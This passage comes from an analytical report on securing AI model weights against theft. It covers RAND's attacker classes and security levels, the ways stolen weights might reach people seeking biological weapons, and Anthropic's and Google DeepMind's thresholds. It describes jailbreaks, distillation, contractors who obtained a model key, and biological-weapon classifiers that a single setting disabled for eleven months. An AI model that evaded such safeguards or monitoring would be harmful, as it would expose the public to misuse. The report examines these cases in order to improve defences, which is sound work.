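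RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them to rate how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

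A score above 1 counts as feasible. Suppose a vector scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Measures against it would go into security level 3 (SL3), because OC3 is the lowest class that could feasibly use it. If OC3 had scored 1, they would go into SL4 instead. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this second pattern, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders may never have considered them. After applying this rule, RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

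For these scores, an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security and that the attacker is whichever member of the class is best at that attack. A score of 5 for OC4 therefore doesn't mean that an OC4 operation would probably get the weights from a developer at SL3.

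Each score also covers only one operation. If a developer's defences left each OC4 operation a 2% chance of success, ten independent operations would have an 18% chance of at least one success. A developer targeted by many states therefore needs better defences than one targeted by a single attacker of the same class.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. This is a serious limitation because security against the top two classes costs the most. RAND thinks the scores may also be too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears of most such operations.

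### What each security level adds

RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class of thief with the same number. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Commercial security products, multifactor login, regular updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | The same fundamentals applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside reviews |
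| SL3 | OC3 | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of OC5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

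RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the corresponding class of attacker, but says more cautiously that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Limits on outgoing data work because the weights of the biggest models take up terabytes, while their answers to users are mostly short text. If a model took up two terabytes and its storage could send out only one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

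They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a developer could not secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Views on defence against states ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the belief that no system will ever be a serious obstacle to OC5. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed proposals, and RAND says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance.

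Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another. A developer with excellent network security could still have its model stolen because an engineer kept a spare copy on a less secure machine.

### What has followed since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026).

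The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. Developers would keep weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and move large files between sites on encrypted physical media. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter secure areas unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the strongest states.

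The main case considered is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose work rival states would badly want to copy or sabotage. Biology is not the focus. A model could become useful to a weapons programme well before it could replace AI researchers, so a developer that waited for automated research before adopting SL5 might leave that model less well protected.

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how developers use to build better models. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. Thieves have more ways to steal insights than model weights, because an employee can give an insight away in conversation, and experts rated several of the methods feasible even for OC1.

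Most biological adversaries would still gain more from stealing weights than from stealing a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The STEM graduate in Righetti's estimate has none of these. The exception is cheap techniques for improving a finished model, which small teams might apply to a model they had downloaded.

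Other researchers have extended RAND's levels from theft to tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards, with tiers based on SL4 and SL5, to stop attackers from planting hidden behaviour in a model.

Public estimates of developers' current security are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, puts the leading companies at about SL3. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. The two sources may refer to different companies or dates. If both are right about the same company, it is at about SL3 overall but fails a requirement that starts at SL2.

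Better information may come from an inquiry by the US congressman Ro Khanna. At the end of September 2026 he asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about known attempts to steal their weights and about their defences, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

### Stealing weights and making a biological weapon

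Hacking skills spread more easily than the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Hackers can put much of what they know into software, and RAND notes that ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise search systems for known flaws. Hackers can also test an idea in seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. Hacking is mostly desk work, which is where AI has helped novices most. AI may therefore increase the number of capable hackers faster than the number of people who can make a biological weapon. This applies less to OC4 and OC5, which also need spies and people who can get into buildings.

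Ability is much more common than intent in biology. In Righetti's baseline, roughly 90,000 people could make and release an epidemic virus, but only two or three a year start trying. The reverse is probably true of stealing weights from a well-defended developer, which many organisations would like to do but few could. RAND cites an FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. If even a small part of that effort were aimed at AI companies, it would exceed all known interest in biological weapons.

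The motives for stealing a model are also more ordinary than those for a biological attack. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, a fraction of what it cost to train Gemini Ultra, so a thief could profit from one without wanting to kill anyone. Few people could profit from an epidemic. A security team can reasonably assume that someone wants its model and ask only whether they could take it, whereas the number of people who would attempt a biological attack is one of the largest uncertainties in estimating that risk.

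There is far more evidence about hacking than about biological attacks. RAND cites 231 hacking operations by American spy agencies in 2011 alone, and a database listing at least 186 software flaws found in 2022 that attackers had exploited. RAND could therefore check most of its 38 vectors against real attacks. Righetti had to use evidence from assassinations and heists because there have been so few biological attacks.

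There is little evidence about stolen weights in particular. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, from Meta in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in 2024. A thief can copy weights without changing the original, so the owner may never know about a successful theft, as SecurityWeek points out. A biological attack, by contrast, makes people ill if it works but may leave no trace if it fails, as most of Aum's did.

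Deterrence is weaker against theft. Police can arrest hackers at home, but those who work for a foreign government have legal cover, which RAND lists among the resources of OC4. Such a government may worry less about punishment than about exposing a secret software flaw by using it. Punishing the government can also start a wider dispute. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing threatened reprisals when American officials considered sanctions on Chinese companies over the alleged copying of US models. A state that used a biological weapon would risk military retaliation and lasting disgrace, though neither threat means much to someone like Asahara.

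A developer can't recall stolen weights, just as nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic. Health authorities can limit an outbreak while it is happening, but a developer has no equivalent way to contain a leaked model. However, a theft doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and the stolen model loses its advantage as better ones become available for download, which may not take long. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but performs at the frontier in some categories.

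### Actors who rank high on one scale and low on the other

The ratings below are rough judgements, not RAND's. They cover what each actor could do without help from AI.

| Actor | Likely class as a weight thief | Ability to make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| STEM graduate acting alone | OC1 at most | Very low |
| Pathogen researcher with a laboratory | OC1 at most | High for one person |
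| Engineer at an AI company | OC3, as an insider | Very low |
| Cybercrime syndicate | OC3 | Very low |
| Sect like Aum | Up to OC3 | Low, despite years of effort |
| Moderately resourced state | OC3 or OC4 | Moderate |
| Leading cyber power | OC4 or OC5 | High if it chose to build a programme |

The pathogen researcher ranks near the bottom in ability to steal weights but fairly high in ability to misuse biology, and the syndicate is the reverse. States rank fairly high in both, because a government can hire hackers as well as biologists. The two rankings are therefore related, but a developer can't infer one from the other.

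RAND counts well-resourced terrorist organisations as OC3, which probably overstates what some of them can do. Aum's biological work shows that a rich group can still lack the specialists it needs. However, its sarin programme cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than the OC3 budget of $1 million, and that kind of money could attract hackers.

### How stolen weights could reach biological actors

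Most actors in the table would need someone else to steal a model for them. In his letters, Khanna says that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI. The consequences of either theft would depend on who else got a copy.

**A thief leaks or sells the weights.** A syndicate might steal a model for ransom and publish it if the developer refused to pay. People who downloaded it would still need powerful computers, or someone to run it for them.

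A more capable thief may pose less risk of spreading the weights. A state, for example, has good reasons to keep its copy secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give rivals the model. As an invented example, suppose a syndicate has a 2% chance a year of stealing a model and would publish or sell it half the time, while a state has a 10% chance of stealing it but would lose control of it one time in fifty. The yearly chance that the weights spread is then 1% from the syndicate and 0.2% from the state. A careless state or a discreet syndicate would reverse the result.

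Model weights from Meta and Mistral have leaked. Neither leak is known to have helped anyone with biological weapons, and both models were far weaker than today's. There is no publicly known sale of stolen weights to anyone seeking biological weapons.

A partial version of this pathway may already have occurred through distillation, one of RAND's 38 vectors, in which a new model is trained on another model's outputs. The copier gets a similar model without obtaining the original weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) likewise finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. China denies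 that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

Shepard and Eastland reported that a White House official said in July that the government had evidence of Moonshot improperly using American models to build its latest one. If that is right, some abilities of closed models are already in models that anyone can download. It is not publicly known whether dangerous biological knowledge was also copied. That may be less likely than for other subjects, because a model that refuses to answer a question gives the copier little to learn from.

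According to CBS News, it emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic noticed this and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if those people had been running a stolen copy of the model.

**A state steals for its own programme.** An intelligence service would steal the weights and pass them to a weapons institute, whose scientists could then use the model without a foreign company monitoring them. No such case is publicly known. North Korea seems one of the more plausible candidates, since it reportedly spends heavily on hacking and the US State Department says it has an offensive biological programme. But its hackers have other work to do, and the institute might find a freely downloadable model good enough.

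The distillation cases are weak evidence for this pathway. They suggest, unsurprisingly, that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but they provide no information about weapons.

**An insider takes the weights.** An employee could copy them for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign intelligence service, and publish them or hand them over. The known leaks come closest to this. Meta's model leaked after the company had been sharing it with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The group used the model but is not reported to have taken the weights, and nothing public suggests a biological motive.

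Most insiders at an AI company would need a partner who knew biology. The exceptions are the biologists whom developers employ to test their models, who have the scientific training and may also work with versions that don't refuse dangerous questions. They could get biological advice from the model without stealing anything, so limits on copying the weights would do little to stop them. Logging their queries and having a second person review the queries would do more.

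## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that describes which biological adversaries it tries to stop, and how. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The latest public version appears to be 3.4, from July 2026.

In the early versions, Anthropic promised that if a model could do certain dangerous things, the company would apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and hold the model back until those protections were in place. Since March 2025, two thresholds have covered biology. Anthropic has barely changed the lower one, which is about people with little training, but has rewritten the higher one twice.

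| Version | Whom a model would help at the lower threshold | Whom it would help at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (CBRN-3) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams (CBRN-4) |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The same people | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
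| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | The same people | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Version 3 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from both thresholds. Anthropic now calls the thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

### Graduates and state programmes in 2025

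Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate STEM degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The test compared what attackers could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise.

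This is close to the STEM graduate in Righetti's estimate. Righetti's data imply that most successful graduates would need at least the full year allowed, so an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran could miss much of the help that CBRN-3 covers.

The 2023 baseline makes the threshold stricter than a baseline of current tools would. Suppose a graduate had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023, has 3% with today's open-weight models, and would have 4% with a new Claude model. The new model quadruples the chance relative to 2023, but raises it by a third relative to the tools the graduate already has, which is the comparison NIST recommends. Anthropic chose the fixed baseline to measure how much risk the current generation of models creates as a whole.

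Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added the CBRN-4 threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, such as by designing a novel weapon or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. A private group as rich as Aum could hire such entry-level biologists, so even in 2025 the "state" threshold partly covered well-funded private groups.

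CBRN-3 models required ASL-3, which has separate standards for deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously useful help from the model, and that it would quickly find and fix jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic acknowledged that a model might be unable to pass these tests if anyone could download its weights, so it probably could not have released a CBRN-3 model with open weights under this policy.

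Anthropic expected the CBRN-4 capability threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, including security against theft by state-level actors. It promised to specify ASL-4 later but replaced the whole scheme before doing so.

### Which thieves ASL-3 is meant to stop

Section 4.2 of version 2.2 lists the attackers that ASL-3 security covers and those it leaves out.

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
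| Terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing, able to exploit previously unknown software flaws |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees with no access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

In RAND's terms this is roughly OC1 to OC3, minus the insiders whom RAND puts in OC3.

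Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of its security standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The standard therefore depended on the biological evaluations. If Anthropic could no longer show that a model gave state programmes little help, it would lose its reason for leaving them out.

The argument also covers only the thief's own use of the model, but a non-state group with state backing might sell or publish the weights.

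### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

Before May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers even an ordinary engineer who can request temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees best placed to steal a model.

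Anthropic reasoned that CBRN-3 is about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they did not change the risk much.

To check the argument with invented numbers, suppose that each year there is a 50% chance of a universal jailbreak that works for two weeks before Anthropic fixes it, and a 1% chance that an insider publishes the weights. Suppose also that the model would stay ahead of the best open-weight models for a year after a leak. On average, the jailbreak then gives the public one week of unguarded access a year, and the leak gives about half a week. This supports Anthropic's argument, though a 2% chance of a leak would make the two about equal.

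How long access lasts also matters, because two weeks would be little use to a lone actor whose project takes a year, but a copy of the weights could be used throughout. The Meta and Mistral leaks seem to have come from people who already had access rather than outside hackers.

Anthropic still planned defences against these insiders, although the standard excludes them. In its security plans of October 2024, Anthropic (2026) intended to end permanent high-level access to the weights, require another employee's approval for temporary access, and plant fake weights to catch thieves. These measures would hinder an engineer with access as well as an outsider. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not have to show that they would stop such an engineer.

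### Two columns in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises the two biological rows from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model; precautions against opportunistic theft |
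| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats | A similar argument that holds even for well-resourced attackers; security roughly at RAND's SL4 |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan probably goes further than its recommendation. ASL-3 security covers organised criminals and terrorists, while the recommendation's phrase "opportunistic theft" is closer to the wording of the older ASL-2 standard, which was meant to stop "most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

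For novel weapons the relationship is reversed, and Anthropic makes no such prediction. SL4 is meant to defend against leading state cyber units, which ASL-3 leaves out. The wording "at least as strong" allows Anthropic to do more, but it could follow its plan for a CB-2 model without having any defence designed to stop these units, even though its recommendation is about them.

The recommended level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible agreement to follow the same rules. If a major cyber power joined such an agreement, a developer might need less than SL4, provided the agreement held.

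The policy now addresses the insiders whom version 2.2 excluded, but in the row on AI that can automate research, where Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Neither biological row specifically mentions malicious employees.

Version 3 keeps the ASL names only for protections already in use. For future models, Anthropic decided that fixed lists of controls were too rigid and that developers should instead argue that their systems are safe against specific kinds of actor. Such arguments are easier to adapt than lists but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

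### A stand-in for a rare specialist

In version 3.0, a model reached the higher threshold if it could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources produce weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19.

Since version 3.3, the threshold has required a model to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to carry out the whole project, from design to deployment. Without it, or with only the AI of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes suggest that there are hundreds of such specialists, and that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes.

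Anthropic explained the revision in its changelog by saying that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". There is a reasonable case for that. Any good research assistant significantly helps an expert team, so a threshold based on significant help might apply to almost every advanced model. A model that replaces a person the team cannot find, however, removes a specific obstacle.

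The new wording may still miss a large increase in risk. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of recruiting a specialist. With one, its chance of success is 30%, and without one it is 1%, so its overall chance of success is 3.9%. If a model raised the chance without a specialist from 1% to 8%, the overall chance would rise to 10.2%. The model would significantly help the team, but it would still be a poor replacement for a specialist and would not come near the new threshold.

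Anthropic's new threshold requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. The damage required fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse, so some weapons that were too limited for the old definition now count. A model that gives large but partial help with the very worst weapons met the old threshold but may not meet the new one. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) describes the change as a softening, which is true only of the help required.

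The change also affects testing. A direct test would compare teams using the model with teams that have a specialist. Only hundreds of these specialists exist, and few would want to spend months in an experiment, so Anthropic will probably have to rely on shorter tasks and expert judgement. Zhang's survey of developers' policies closed in April 2026, so it recorded the older definition.

### The collective-action argument

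Anthropic says it has not committed to following the industry column on its own because of a collective-action problem. The world's risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

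Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons when it announced version 3. The first was that tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The second was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and government action on safety had been slow.

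When applied to theft, Anthropic's argument is stronger if more developers have comparable models. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance a year of losing its weights, so the chance that thieves get at least one model is 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls only to 20%. If all three do so, it falls to 3%, which illustrates Anthropic's point. But if only one of the three has a model past CB-2, that company can cut the total from 10% to 1% by itself.

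The argument is also stronger for pausing than for security, because a company that pauses falls behind, while one that protects its weights takes on a burden but can keep working. Security may even protect its lead, since a rival might otherwise steal the weights. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is not yet possible to show how hard the higher levels are. But Anthropic recommends SL4 for novel weapons, so the difficulty of SL5 does not explain why it promises less than SL4 in its own plan.

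Critics objected first that Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and that abandoning them makes it harder for companies and governments to coordinate in future. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it would have had to break its word. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments and that ambitious public goals work better.

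A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 applies similar reasoning before any rival has created such a danger.

A second objection, which thezvi makes in a follow-up post, is that if the industry column describes what it takes to keep risk low, a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. He adds that Anthropic should at least meet its own recommendations while it is ahead, and cites Peter Wildeford's view that failing to do so would mark the failure of voluntary self-governance. Anthropic does not really dispute the logic, but replies that one company cannot guarantee the result. It promises to report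 any gap between its protections and its recommendations.

The remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are defined by their ability to automate AI research to a specified degree, not by their biological capabilities. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. A model that crossed CB-2 but not the AI research threshold would trigger neither promise, nor the policy's automatic requirement for outside review. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could request a review.

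Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since emphasized legislation more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI laws alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. Binding rules would address the collective-action problem directly, because other companies would have to follow them too.

### Which models have crossed the thresholds

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Version 2.2 of the policy required these stronger protections whenever Anthropic could not rule this out, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

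By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of biological misuse was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before the trial ended.

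The same month, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the next threshold. This threshold concerns the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher, not biology. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it, but said its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the technical report published with the model). Anthropic thought the model could save even experts substantial time. It rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons that remained after safeguards as "very low but not negligible".

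In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Two weeks earlier, version 3.3 of the policy had replaced the threshold's "significantly help" wording with a requirement that the model be able to stand in for a rare specialist.

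Mythos 5 would seem to have met the first half of the previous definition. The second half would have depended on whether the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. No public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the definition to get this result, but the result would have been harder to defend under the older one.

Crossing the CB-2 threshold might have changed little in how Anthropic acted, because it had already extended its safeguards to more kinds of biological research. The public effect would have been greater, because Anthropic would have had to explain in its next Risk Report how far its security fell short of the SL4 level it recommends for such a model. In September 2026, Anthropic again chose the lower threshold, treating Claude Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one.

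According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its IPO. The criticism described in the article is about AI that can build its own successors, so the activation may have nothing to do with the biological thresholds.

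### Eleven months without the biological filters

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and disclosed a serious failure in the ASL-3 safeguards.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and correct Claude's answers. The gap began when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the gap the most serious thing in the report it covers.

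According to the more detailed Russian account, about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. A setting intended only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the monitoring systems. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the raw transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 62 were read closely. Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

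The argument over stolen weights does not account for insiders like the contractors, who did not need to steal anything to use Claude without its biological filters.

The direct danger was probably small. Even if every contractor were as likely to attempt an attack as one of Righetti's PhD biologists, 50,000 contractors would make about one attempt every 67 years. Someone with harmful aims might apply for such a job, but they would have had to know that the filters were off. Nine in every million conversations were flagged, although that figure depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous ones.

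Anthropic had planned several layers of safeguards, so that monitoring would catch what the classifiers missed. If classifiers miss 5% of dangerous requests and monitoring misses 20% of the remainder, only 1% escape both, assuming the layers fail independently. In this failure, a single setting disabled both layers and let everything through.

Version 2.2 allowed looser safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. If Anthropic regarded the contractors as trusted users, vetting was the main control still working.

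Anthropic also learned in April 2026 that several contractors had found a flaw and obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. This may be the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview described earlier.

Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February. In August, it raised its earlier risk rating for known weapons, though no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other problems remained undetected. That is sensible, since the safeguard had failed from its first month without anyone noticing. The failure also means that "ASL-3 is active" describes Anthropic's intentions more accurately than the protection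 on every copy of the model.

The disclosure is some evidence in favour of version 3, because Anthropic revealed an embarrassing failure in a report that earlier versions of the policy did not require. But outsiders learned of the failure months after Anthropic did, and could not have found it themselves.

### State institutions among the users

In its 2025 thresholds, Anthropic linked ordinary product use mainly to novices and expected state programmes to matter later. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and some of the people involved worked for state institutions.

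Over one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts associated with institutions of adversarial states, according to quotations in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. In one case, a military research facility sought help with potentially dangerous virus research that it described as civilian. These findings show that state scientists will use an American company's product despite the risk that the company is watching, but they do not show that a government was building a weapon.

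Anthropic said that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping sophisticated users with dangerous biological research, so it aimed most of its safeguards at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It said it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, and it restricts a wide range of biological questions on newer ones such as Fable 5.

This removes much of the reason for leaving targeted state operations out of ASL-3 security. Anthropic excluded them in 2025 because it expected tests to confirm that its models would not help states much. It has since responded to the uncertainty by strengthening its product safeguards. Those safeguards offer no protection against a state that steals the weights, and in its published plan Anthropic still promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

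Anthropic is also preparing for stronger attacks on the product itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic says it met this goal in October 2026, ahead of schedule. It hopes this approach will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. A large team working for a government would be a stronger opponent than bounty hunters and would have no reason to report what it found.

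## The safety policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

In 2025 Anthropic left targeted state hacking out of its security standard because it expected its models to give states little help with weapons. Google DeepMind argues instead that the people its models would help most are unlikely to be able to steal them. OpenAI and Meta also describe the biological attackers they worry about, but don't use those descriptions to decide which model thieves to guard against.

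### Google DeepMind's biological thresholds

As of July 2026, the latest version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that Google DeepMind listed was version 3.1, from April.

Google DeepMind's framework has one main threshold for CBRN weapons, called a critical capability level. A model reaches it if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much money or how many people count as medium resources, and it doesn't quantify "severe".

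Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for help that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. An attack like the Rajneeshee poisonings, which killed nobody, might meet this threshold. Before releasing a model at either level to the public, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For the critical level, it must also write a safety case, an argument that outsiders or colleagues could assess. The company recommends a specific degree of weight security only for the critical level.

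Both thresholds concern the same modestly equipped actors, and the framework has no threshold for better-equipped ones. A model would therefore cross neither threshold if it greatly helped a state's weapons institute but was too hard for anyone else to use.

### Why Google DeepMind stops short of SL3

For a model at the critical level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with some additions. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, had recommended plain SL2.

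The stated reason is that theft of such a model could be highly damaging, because defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build. However, the low- to medium-resourced actors who would probably gain the most are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as RAND's OC3 class, which includes cybercrime syndicates.

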